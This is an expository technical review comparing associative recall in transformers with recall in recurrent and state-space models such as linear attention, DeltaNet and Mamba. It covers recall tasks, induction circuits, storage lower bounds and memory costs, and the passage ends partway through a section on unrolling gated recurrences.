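# Associative recall in state-space and recurrent models compared with attention

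## Recall tasks, attention and the fixed-size recurrent state

Associative recall is the ability to retrieve something that appeared earlier in an input from a partial cue. In the simplest laboratory version a model reads a list of key-value pairs, then reads one of the keys again, and has to produce the value that went with it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

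A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3. The letters are the keys, the digits are the values, and the C at the end is the query.

Ordinary text often requires associative recall. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one at every step. Once a document has mentioned Tim Rice, a later "Tim" should make "Rice" a likely next token, even if the name was rare in the training data. Most large language models are transformers, which handle this with attention: they keep a separate record of every token so far and compare the current token with all of them. The memory and computation needed for each new token therefore grow with the input. Recurrent models avoid this growth by carrying a fixed-size state from token to token and updating it at each step. These include linear attention, delta-rule models, and state-space models such as Mamba.

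Recurrent models predict most text about as well as attention models do, but they are worse at recall. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained four recurrent designs and a transformer, each with about 340 million parameters. On ordinary tokens, the losses differed by at most 0.04 nats, a unit of prediction error. On tokens that completed a rare word pair already present in the context, the recurrent models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's.

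### Four recall tasks

Research on associative memory in neural networks goes back to the 1960s, but the task in its present form comes mainly from *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016). The paper used strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the question marks separate the pairs from the query and the target is 9. Because the query comes last, an ordinary recurrent network has to encode every pair in its hidden units before it sees the query. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, got 61% of test strings wrong with 20 recurrent units, about 2% with 50 and none with 100. A network with an additional associative memory, which stored pairs in a matrix of rapidly changing weights, got only 1.8% wrong with 20 units.

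Some later versions of the recall task were very easy. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of only 16, then tested them on longer sequences. Mamba's accuracy stayed perfect up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the model had to retain only one relevant association over that distance and could ignore the rest.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers with gated convolutions, an attention-free family closely related to recurrent models. (The first author is Simran Arora; Aryaman Arora is first author of the 2025 study in the opening example.) They found that 82% of the average gap in language-modelling quality came from recall of word pairs seen earlier in the context, yet the same gated convolutions solved the standard recall test perfectly. They concluded that the test was too easy because it had a single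 query at a fixed position and fewer than 50 possible tokens. Real text requires several recalls in one pass, at varying distances, over a large vocabulary.

Their replacement is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. Formally, take a sequence of tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$. For every position $i$, if the token $x_i$ already occurred at some earlier position $j$, the model should output $x_{j+1}$, the token that came after it. Given

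A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

the right outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Their experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512.

Researchers have since varied the task. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) reserves half of the vocabulary for keys and half for values, scatters the queries among random padding tokens, and scores only the outputs at the queries. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025), a token that serves as a key in one sequence can be a value in the next, so a model cannot learn fixed roles for tokens. Aryaman Arora's group returned to a single query but kept the large vocabulary. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

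The copying task has no keys. A model reads a string and then a marker, and must reproduce the whole string in order. Lindqvist and Orvieto feed the model the correct copy so far at each step and score only its next token. The cue is then whatever came just before, which can be ambiguous when a random string repeats a token. Every token in the source is eventually an answer.

Needle-in-a-haystack tests, by contrast, require a model to store little and ignore a lot. The tester hides one sentence, such as a made-up fact about a city, in a long stretch of unrelated text and then asks a question that only that sentence answers. The length of the text and the position of the sentence vary between trials. A model could therefore do well on a needle test and badly on MQAR with a few dozen pairs, even though both are called recall tests.

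### Softmax attention and the induction circuit

An attention layer computes three vectors from the vector $x_t$ that represents the token at position $t$: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Training sets the three matrices that do this. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of all the values so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i$$

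The score $q_t^\top k_i$ is a dot product, which is large when the query and key point the same way. Most implementations also divide it by the square root of the vector length. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which produces weights that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between scores. If one key scores 5 at the ninth token of the opening example and the other eight score 0, the matching position receives 95% of the weight. If that key scores 10, the position receives 99.96%.

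A single attention layer nonetheless has trouble with the example. The query from the final C matches the key from the first C, at position 3, but the value there also comes from C. The answer is at position 4, where the key comes from the token 3 and doesn't match the query. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one-layer transformers did no better than guessing on MQAR, while two-layer transformers solved it.

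In a 2021 Transformer Circuits Thread article, Elhage and colleagues showed how two layers get around the problem. Their circuit uses two attention heads (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer).

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it puts most of its weight on the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. The vector at position 2 then encodes something like "2, preceded by A", and the one at position 4 encodes something like "3, preceded by C". This binds each key to its value in the vector at the value's position.

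The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from the "preceded by" part of these vectors and its queries from the current token's identity. At the final C, the query matches only the key at position 4. Softmax concentrates the attention weight there, the value vector carries the identity of the token 3, and the head's output raises the model's score for 3 as the next token. This works for any tokens, including random ones, because the mechanism doesn't depend on which words usually follow which.

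Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same circuit in larger transformers, where it is much harder to identify from the weights. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises the probability of the token it attends to.

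Another experiment tested whether the second layer itself matters. In a modified transformer, each head could blend the key of the current token with the key of the token before it. With this change, one-layer models could use earlier context in a way that ordinary one-layer models could not. So recall needs a key that reflects the previous token, which an earlier attention layer can provide. Many recurrent blocks instead use a short convolution, a filter that mixes each token with the few before it.

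### Linear attention, the forget gate and the delta rule

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from the observation that attention without the exponential can be computed in a different order. With plain dot products as weights, the output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q_t)$, and the query no longer has to meet each key separately. The layer can add up the products $v_i k_i^\top$ first and multiply by the query afterwards:

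$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The term $v_t k_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix that yields $v_t$ when multiplied by a unit vector in the direction of $k_t$, and zero when multiplied by any vector at right angles to it. The state $S_t$ is the sum of these matrices, and its size does not depend on how many of them went in. (The original version also transforms keys and queries with a feature map and divides by a running total. Many later models drop the division, which can be numerically unstable.)

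In the example, suppose an earlier step has bound each key to its value, so the layer writes the pairs (A, 2), (C, 3), (F, 9) and (D, 1). If the four key vectors have length one and are mutually perpendicular, multiplying the state by the vector for C returns exactly the vector for 3. If the other keys each have a dot product of 0.2 with the key for C, the result also includes a fifth of the vectors for 2, 9 and 1, an error called interference. Softmax attention suppresses this error. With scores of 10 for the match and 2 for each of the others, it gives a wrong pair about one three-thousandth of the right pair's weight, while linear attention would give it a fifth.

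The outer-product memory is older than transformers. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent, apart from the normalisation, to networks that Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s. The 2016 network of Ba and colleagues also used an outer-product memory, though it stored hidden states paired with themselves and shrank the whole matrix by 5% at every step.

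That shrinking survives in current models as the forget gate:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

where the layer computes $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input. (Some versions use one such number per column of the state, or per head.) The gate keeps the state from growing without bound and lets it shed old material, but it fades everything it applies to at the same rate, wanted or not. With $\alpha$ at a constant 0.99, a pair has 37% of its original strength after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. Holding on to a distant pair therefore requires the model to keep $\alpha_t$ very close to 1 throughout.

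The delta rule is more selective. Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention from a much older learning rule (Widrow and Hoff, 1960), and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way to train the resulting model, DeltaNet, efficiently enough to reach 1.3 billion parameters. The update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

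The layer first reads the state's current output for the new key, $S_{t-1}k_t$. It subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the example continued with "C 5". If the key has length one, reading C back afterwards gives $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one, so at full strength the answer is 5. Plain linear attention would return the sum of the vectors for 3 and 5. If "C 3" occurred twice instead, plain linear attention would return 3 at double strength. Under the delta rule there would be no difference to write, so the memory would stay unchanged, as the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes.

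Yang and colleagues interpret the same equation as one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. A recurrent layer of this kind therefore trains a tiny linear model on the pairs as they arrive. If the keys for C and F overlap, correcting what the state returns for C also changes what it returns for F, by the size of the correction times the overlap.

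### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba is a state-space model, a design from control theory and signal processing, and its equations look less like attention. The block works as follows, in the notation of Koren and colleagues.

The input vector first splits into two branches. In the main branch, a linear projection doubles its width (in the standard configuration), and a short convolution then mixes each token with the ones just before it, by default the previous three. A simple nonlinearity then produces the vector $\hat{x}_t$. When the block reaches the token 3 in the example, $\hat{x}_t$ can therefore also contain information about the C.

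From $\hat{x}_t$ the block computes three further quantities: a write vector $B_t$, a read vector $C_t$, and a positive step size $\Delta_t$ for each channel (a channel is one coordinate of $\hat{x}_t$). Every channel $d$ has its own small strip of state $h^d$, with $N$ entries, and updates it like this:

$$h_t^d = \exp(\Delta_t^d A^d)\odot h_{t-1}^d + \hat{x}_t^d\,\Delta_t^d B_t, \qquad \hat{y}_t^d = h_t^d\cdot C_t$$

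The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of $A$ are negative and stay fixed after training, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a decay. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both decay and writing. A large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the old state and writes the current input strongly. A $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the old state nearly unchanged and writes very little, so the block can skip filler. $B_t$ determines where in the strip the input goes and $C_t$ determines which combination of entries comes out, so they act roughly as key and query, with $\hat{x}_t$ as the value. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of Mamba on random sequences, describes the successor Mamba-2 in similar terms, with an input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1 that is closely related to the forget gate.

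The second branch is the multiplicative gate. It projects the same input separately, bypasses both the convolution and the state, and multiplies the main branch's output entry by entry before the final linear projection. The gate can silence or amplify a channel at the current position, but it cannot move information from one token to another.

Gu and Dao tested these parts separately on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A state-space layer with fixed write, decay and read scored 18.3%. The same fixed layer inside the full Mamba block, including the gate, scored 56.4%. A layer whose write, decay and read depend on the input scored 97.0% without the gate, and the complete Mamba block scored 99.8%. Most of the gain came from input-dependent updating, at least on this task, which consists largely of deciding what to ignore.

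### How the memory grows

A transformer layer adds one key and one value to its cache for every token it reads and normally never changes them. Gu and Dao describe this as not compressing the context at all. A recurrent layer instead overwrites a fixed-size state at each token, so its memory use and work per token stay constant however long the input gets.

The difference shows up early. Lindqvist and Orvieto's small models have a width of 64 with four heads, which gives the linear-attention versions a state of 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 entries per layer. A softmax layer of that width stores 128 numbers per token, so its cache matches the recurrent state after eight tokens. Their 64-pair version of MQAR has 384 tokens:

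| Layer (width 64, four heads) | Effect of a new token on the memory | Entries after 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | appends a key and a value | 49,152 |
| Linear attention | adds an outer product to the state | 1,024 |
| Linear attention with forget gate | shrinks the state, then adds | 1,024 |
| Delta rule | corrects the value under the new key | 1,024 |

Mamba's state also has a fixed size, with $N$ entries for each channel of the expanded input. It therefore cannot hold an unlimited number of key-value pairs, though practical models may not come near that limit. The one-layer transformers that failed MQAR had every token in their cache, so a large cache is not enough for recall either.

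### Interchange interventions and ablations

Accuracy shows whether a model recalls, and says little about how. Two experimental methods go further.

An interchange intervention replaces the vector that a model component produces at one position with the vector the same component produced on a different input, then runs the rest of the computation. If the prediction changes accordingly, the output depends on that vector. Aryaman Arora's group used the method on small models trained on recall with 32 pairs. They first replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which cut the probability that their largest transformer assigned to the correct answer from 100% to 4.8%. Then, still on the corrupted input, they restored a single original vector at the entrance to the second layer. Restoring it at the value's position brought the probability back to 100%, while restoring it at the key's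 or the query's position left it near 5%. So after one layer, the information about the key was stored at the value token, as expected from an induction circuit. If restoring the vector at the query had worked instead, the first layer would have done the whole lookup without storing anything at the value beforehand, which they call direct retrieval.

An ablation removes or silences a component and measures what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads in small transformers and measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of that improvement depended on induction heads. Ablation can mislead when another component can do similar work. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the heads that copy token by token and found that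 the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word, because another set of heads, which copies whole words by meaning, was still active.

Researchers disagree about how much recurrent models can recall, how they do it, and why they fall short. In *Zoology*, the width that gated convolutions needed grew with input length, while a transformer's hardly changed. Koren and colleagues calculate that Mamba's state must grow in proportion to the number of pairs. These results leave open whether the constraint matters at the sizes people train. In the equations above, linear attention looks like softmax attention with one function removed, but Arora and colleagues found through interventions that most of the recurrent models they tested did not use the transformer's two-layer induction. The sharpest dispute is over whether the recall gap with attention comes from storage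 or training. Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that it is mainly a problem of optimisation, because recurrent models learned MQAR only within a narrow range of learning rates. Lindqvist and Orvieto report that a single linear-attention layer can learn to retrieve thousands of pairs when trained directly on the task, and that ordinary language-model training does not reliably teach such a model even to copy.

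## The case that a fixed-size state limits recall

A recurrent model reads its input once, so anything it will need later has to be in its state, and a fixed-size state can take only a fixed number of values. Several papers from 2023 and 2024 argue that recurrent models recall less than transformers because their state runs out of room. The argument doesn't depend on how a model updates its state, so it applies to Mamba, linear attention, delta-rule models and any future recurrent design.

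### The counting argument

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the simplest version of this limit, for copying. They define a recurrent model broadly, as a finite set of states, a rule that turns the current state and the next token into a new state, and a rule that turns a state into an output. The rules can be arbitrarily complex, and the model can have any number of parameters. In the copying task, the model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, then a marker, and has to reproduce the string.

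Once the model reaches the marker, it can't look at the input again. Its first output token depends only on its state. Its next state depends on that state and on the token it has just written, and so on to the end, so one state leads to one output string. A state of $S$ bits has $2^S$ possible values, which means the model can write at most $2^S$ different strings. It might have read any of $V^n$ strings, all equally likely. Hence

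$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{2^S}{V^n}$$

A state of 1,024 entries with 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. If the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, each random token carries 12 bits, so the state has room for 16,384 / 12, or about 1,365 tokens. Beyond that length, the upper bound on the chance of a perfect copy falls very fast, to 1 in 256 at 1,366 tokens and below 1 in $10^{16}$ at 1,370.

A perfect copy is a harsh standard, since a model could keep half of a long string and get half of the tokens right. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, derives a limit for imperfect recall of key-value pairs. If a model answers each query correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$, a standard result called Fano's inequality implies that its state carries at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits about each value. The values are independent, so these amounts add up, and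 the number of pairs can be at most

$$\frac{S}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

With the same state and vocabulary, the limit at 90% accuracy is 1,671 pairs. Zhou also applies the limit to Titans and TTT, two designs whose state is a small neural network that keeps training while it processes input. The weights of that network are a fixed number of bits, so a better update rule can only make fuller use of them, although some earlier work had described these designs as escaping the trade-off.

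A state that grows in proportion to the input is also sufficient to copy it. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024) gives a construction of a state-space layer with one column of state for every position. The layer writes each token into the column for its position, then reads the tokens back in order. This is close to a transformer's cache, except that the state's length must be fixed in advance.

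The bound is tightest for random tokens, because ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits to store. The softmax model that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained has a loss of 2.39 nats per ordinary token, or about 3.4 bits. An ideal compressor using that model could fit roughly 4,700 tokens of such text into the same 16,384 bits.

The state size a model needs depends on how many associations it must store, not on the length of the input. If a million tokens contain ten facts worth keeping, the state needs room for only ten facts. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) makes this precise for a variant of associative recall in which keys can recur. A pure state-space model needs a number of bits proportional to $W \log W$, where $W$ is the number of possible tokens, regardless of sequence length, whereas a pure transformer needs attention windows that grow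 with the sequence.

### How two attention layers copy a long string

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies strings whose length is exponential in its width. It extends the induction circuit, which matches only the current token. Their transformer finds an earlier token preceded by the same $n$ tokens it has just generated, and outputs that token.

The first layer has to give every position a list of its recent tokens. Each of its attention heads averages a fixed number of the latest tokens. Multiplying the average of the last three tokens by three gives their sum, and subtracting the sum of the last two leaves the token two places back. With enough heads, a small feed-forward network can isolate each of the last $n$ tokens this way. Every position then has a key made of the $n$ tokens before it, a value made of its own token, and a query made of the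 latest $n$ tokens, including its own.

The second layer is a single head that can attend to any earlier position. The score between a query and a key is $n$ if all $n$ tokens match and slightly lower if any differ. Multiplying the scores by a large factor gives the matching key almost all of the softmax weight, so the head copies the right token. The first few outputs after the marker have fewer than $n$ copied tokens before them, so the construction handles them separately by counting from the markers at the start and end of the string.

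This fails if the same run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, since the head can't distinguish them. For random strings of length $L$, the chance of a repeat is below $L^2/V^n$. With 4,096 possible tokens and $n = 3$, a string of 1,366 tokens (one more than the recurrent state above could hold) contains a repeat with probability below 1 in 36,000. With $n = 5$, the transformer can copy a million tokens with a failure rate below one in a million. The transformer's width grows only in proportion to $n \log V$.

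The comparison covers the network's size but not its cache. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their transformer still stores something for each token it reads and that, by their counting bound, no model could copy random strings with much less memory.

### Copying and lookup in trained models

A proof that a transformer can copy does not show that training will find the solution, and recurrent models in practice may have states far larger than the task needs. Jelassi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with models that were current in early 2024, training transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, and a smaller LSTM, to copy random strings of letters.

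On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy, and the LSTM didn't learn at all. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about ten times as many. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and were then tested on longer ones. Mamba's and the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings passed 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A transformer with the same kind of restricted heads as in the proof copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

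They also checked whether that transformer had learned the lookup used in the proof by planting repeated runs of letters in the test strings. Repeats of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but it dropped once the repeats reached five, which fits a model that matches on about five letters at a time.

One experiment tested a lookup task with the input in two different orders. In the first version, the model reads a string and then a short run of letters from it, and has to produce what followed that run in the string. In the second, it reads the short run before the string. Mamba and the LSTM did badly on the first version when strings were longer than those they had trained on. On the second, they generalised perfectly to longer strings and beat some of the transformers. A model that sees the short run first can ignore everything in the string that doesn't match it, so it has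 very little to store.

The same pattern appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting that text, but when the prompt contained two copies of a passage and the start of a third, the smallest Pythia completed the third copy more reliably than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words makes a passage harder to compress. It reduced copying accuracy for both kinds of model, but more for Mamba, and the largest Mamba copied no shuffled 300-token passage correctly. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at looking up numbers in a made-up phone book once the book had 70 or more entries. When answering questions about a paragraph, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models performed similarly on short paragraphs, but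 Mamba did worse than Pythia on longer ones.

### Index lookup and a message between two people

Counting strings works when a model has to reproduce its whole input. Recall tasks usually require only one item, so the output is a single token and there are few outputs to count. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a task called index lookup, in which the model reads $N$ tokens and then a number $p$, and has to output the $p$-th token.

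The argument comes from communication complexity, the study of how much two people must tell each other to compute something together. Alice has a list of tokens, and Bob has a number giving a position in that list. Alice can send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the token at that position. Suppose both have a copy of a recurrent model that solves this index lookup task. Alice runs it over her list and sends Bob the final state. Bob feeds in his number and reads off the answer. If the state has $m$ units of $b$ bits each, the message is $mb$ bits long.

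Alice doesn't know which number Bob has, so her message must work for all of them. Bob could therefore recover the whole list by asking for each position in turn, starting from the state she sent each time. If every token is a random 0 or 1, the message must distinguish $2^N$ lists, which takes $N$ bits, so $m$ must be at least $N/b$. A single question at the end therefore requires as much storage as a question about every item. If Bob could send Alice his number first, one token would be enough, much as in the lookup task where the key came before the string.

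A one-layer transformer can solve index lookup with a width that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Recall normally takes two layers because a key has to be bound to the value after it, but in index lookup the key is the position, which a transformer already receives with each token. The $N$ positions need distinguishable vectors. Perpendicular vectors would require $N$ dimensions, but nearly perpendicular ones fit in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$. Bhattamishra and colleagues use vectors whose dot product is at least 3/4 with themselves and at most 1/4 with each other.

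The softmax does the rest. If a multiplier $\eta$ scales the scores, the right position gets a weight of at least

$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}$$

For this to reach 3/4, $\eta$ must be at least $2\ln(3N)$, which is about 16 for a thousand tokens and 30 for a million. A feed-forward network can then recover the token from the weighted average. Linear attention lacks this sharpening, and the lower bound applies to it just as it does to any other recurrent model.

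The result also holds for MQAR. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer of logarithmic width can find the nearest match among earlier items, a task that includes MQAR as a special case, while a recurrent model needs a state whose size is proportional to the input length. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) prove the linear requirement for MQAR directly in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) lists related results, including one on chains of lookups in which each retrieved value is the key for the next. Attention can follow a chain of $k$ steps with about $\log_2 k$ layers, while a recurrent model needs $k$ layers or a much larger width.

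Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove a separation that favours recurrent networks. One-layer transformers need linear size to check nested brackets of limited depth, which small recurrent networks can do.

### Why chain of thought doesn't help

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helps language models solve many problems, but it doesn't remove this limit for recurrent models. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that if a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than its input, no chain of thought, however long, lets it solve index lookup or associative recall on long inputs, even though the written steps might seem to provide extra memory.

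A recurrent model writes its chain of thought from its state, so the chain of thought cannot recover facts that the state has lost. In the communication argument, once Bob has Alice's message, which stands for the state, he can generate all of the intermediate text himself, but none of it can contain a fact about her list that the message left out. A transformer can look back at the original input at every step, so its chain of thought can bring in more facts from the input.

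Chain of thought helps recurrent models with problems limited by computation rather than memory. Wen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that small recurrent models can solve some problems only by writing out intermediate steps.

The storage limit also affects problems that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree (exactly one path connects any two nodes). Alice takes a string of random bits and builds a graph with two hubs, connecting node $i$ to the first hub if bit $i$ is 0 and to the second if it is 1. Bob picks a number $k$ and adds an edge between nodes $k$ and $k+1$. If their bits differ, his edge joins the two hubs' groups and the graph is a tree. If the bits are equal, the edge closes a loop and the groups stay separate. A recurrent model that recognises trees would therefore let Bob compare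 any two neighbouring bits, which again requires a message about as long as Alice's string. A small transformer can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph, looking up the next edge at each step.

Wen and colleagues then add retrieval in two ways. In the first, the model can write a search pattern, and an ordinary program runs it over the earlier text and appends the match. For example, given the pairs A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 and asked about C, the model would write a pattern that matches the token after C, and the program would return 3. With this tool, a small linear recurrent model can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The model writes its working memory as text and searches for the latest entry when it needs to read something back.

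A search tool that can only return the token after a given token isn't enough. If every second token of the list were the same filler, the tool would return filler for almost every request, and the model would learn nothing about what was at position 40.

The other addition, one transformer layer on top of the recurrent ones, has the same theoretical power. One attention layer is enough because the recurrent layers underneath can pass along the previous token's identity, so the attention layer's keys already contain it. In tests on graphs of 16 to 64 nodes, Mamba with chain of thought got sharply worse as the graphs grew, while Mamba with search was nearly perfect and Mamba with one attention layer did about as well as a transformer. On questions that required finding two relevant paragraphs among up to eight, a Mamba model lost more accuracy than a transformer as irrelevant paragraphs were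 added. When the relevant paragraphs came last, the accuracy of all the models held steady.

Neither addition breaks the bound, because total memory still grows with the input. The search program needs the whole input stored somewhere, and the attention layer needs its cache. Wen and colleagues also note that there is no training data for this kind of search, and that they studied what models can represent, not what models learn in training.

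### How close trained models come to the limit

The bounds hold for any update rule, but they are upper limits, and no recurrent model came near them in the small-scale experiments. The table compares the information a task required when recurrent models began to fail with the number of bits in their state, assuming 16 bits per entry.

| Task | Where accuracy fell | Bits needed there | Bits in the state |
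|---|---|---|---|
| Copying letters (24-layer Mamba trained on up to 50) | just past 50 letters | about 240 | about 25 million |
| Index lookup, 64 possible tokens (recurrent models up to 256 wide) | past 100 tokens | about 600 | at least 4,096 per layer at the largest width |
| MQAR, 4,096 possible values (linear attention, 1,024 entries) | about 32 pairs | 384 | 16,384 |

The last row comes from Lindqvist and Orvieto, whose small models correspond to the worked example above, so the ceiling there is about 1,365 pairs. The phone book task is also far below the capacity limit. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain at most about 2,300 random bits, which would fit in 73 32-bit values. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledged that their large Mamba models could store this much, and attributed the gap to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate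 that for a single-layer model with 128 units of 64 bits, their bound matters only above 8,000 tokens.

Some of the formal upper bounds on recall are too high to constrain anything. Zhou calculates a bound of 18,724 pairs for a small two-layer state-space model with a vocabulary of 32, but the task draws distinct keys from that vocabulary, so a sequence can never contain more than 32 pairs.

A defender of the storage view can reply that most of a recurrent state's theoretical capacity may be unusable, because the model has to write to the state thousands of times with a simple update and read from it with a simple product. The practical limit would then be far below the theoretical one but would still grow with the state. Arora and colleagues found evidence for this weaker claim when they varied the state size of several kinds of model on MQAR. Within each kind, a larger state almost always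 gave better recall. But at the same state size some designs recalled much more than others, which the counting argument can't explain. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes a recall test that a small state could solve in principle, and a model combining the forget gate with the delta rule still failed it at long contexts. So the counting argument establishes that recall must eventually fail as the number of pairs grows, but it gives little help in predicting how many pairs it takes.

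### What attention pays

Transformers avoid this limit because their memory grows with the input. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores 327,680 bytes for each token, so an input of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, on top of 140 GB for the model itself. Qwen3.5-9B has one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. *DeltaS* (2026) reports that its recurrent states take 48 MiB in total, regardless of input length, while its attention layers add 32 KiB per token. The attention cache is therefore larger than the recurrent states after 1,536 tokens.

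The separation results compare models by width or number of parameters, and by that measure a small transformer wins easily. Bhattamishra and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that researchers usually compare, say, a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a 7-billion-parameter state-space model. If models are compared by the memory they use while running, the transformer's advantage on random data mostly disappears, because every model needs memory proportional to what it has to recall. A transformer's memory still grows automatically with its input, whereas the designer of a recurrent model has to choose the state size beforehand.

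Attention in general also cannot be computed with a small state. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) uses the same Alice and Bob argument to prove that computing attention over a stream of $n$ tokens takes memory proportional to $n$ times the dimension of the vectors. *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (2026) describes methods that use less memory, but they only approximate the output, and the memory they need depends on the norms of the key and query vectors. This limits their use for recall, because picking one item out of many requires large scores, and large scores require vectors with large norms. Zhou mentions that a model can instead keep a small summary and reread the entire input for every question, which saves memory but takes more time.

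Designers of recurrent models have responded by enlarging the state, letting it grow slowly or moving part of it outside the model, as *KDA+* (2026) summarises. A state that grows with the logarithm of the input length still falls behind if the number of facts to remember grows in proportion to the input. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a separate record for every token to avoid a fixed limit. It is recurrent because each layer attends to keys and values computed from its own earlier outputs. At 300 million parameters, a six-layer version performed about as well as a twelve-layer one, and its cache was about 30% smaller, though it still grows with every token.

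## The case that recurrence is attention in another form

The storage bounds treat a recurrent model as holding a fixed number of bits and ignore its equations, which look a lot like attention. Unrolling a linear recurrence over time makes each output a weighted sum over past tokens, with weights that come from queries and keys. The strongest claim is that attention and recurrence are two ways to compute the same function, so a recurrent model recalls much as a transformer does, but with different weights.

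### Unrolling a gated recurrence

Take linear attention with a forget gate, whose state is $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ and whose output is $S_t q_t$. The state starts empty. After one token it holds $v_1 k_1^\top$. The second token shrinks that and adds its own pair, and the third does the same again:

$$S_3 = \alpha_3\alpha_2\, v_1k_1^\top + \alpha_3\, v_2k_2^\top + v_3k_3^\top$$

Multiplying by the query $q_3$ turns each $k_i^\top q_3$ into a single number, so the output is a weighted sum of the three value vectors. Stacking all three outputs gives

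$$\begin{pmatrix} o_1\\ o_2\\ o_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} k_1^\top q_1 & 0 & 0\\ \alpha_2\, k_1^\top q_2 & k_2^\top q_2 & 0\\ \alpha_3\alpha_2\, k_1^\top q_3 & \alpha_3\, k_2^\top q_3 & k_3^\top q_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v_1\\ v_2\\ v_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $i$ is the weight that output $t$ gives to token $i$:

$$W_{ti} = (\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{i+1})\; q_t^\top k_i$$

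Entries above the diagonal are zero because no output can depend on later tokens. If both decays are 0.9 and the third query scores 1 with the first key and 0.2 with the other two, the third row is 0.81, 0.18 and 0.2.

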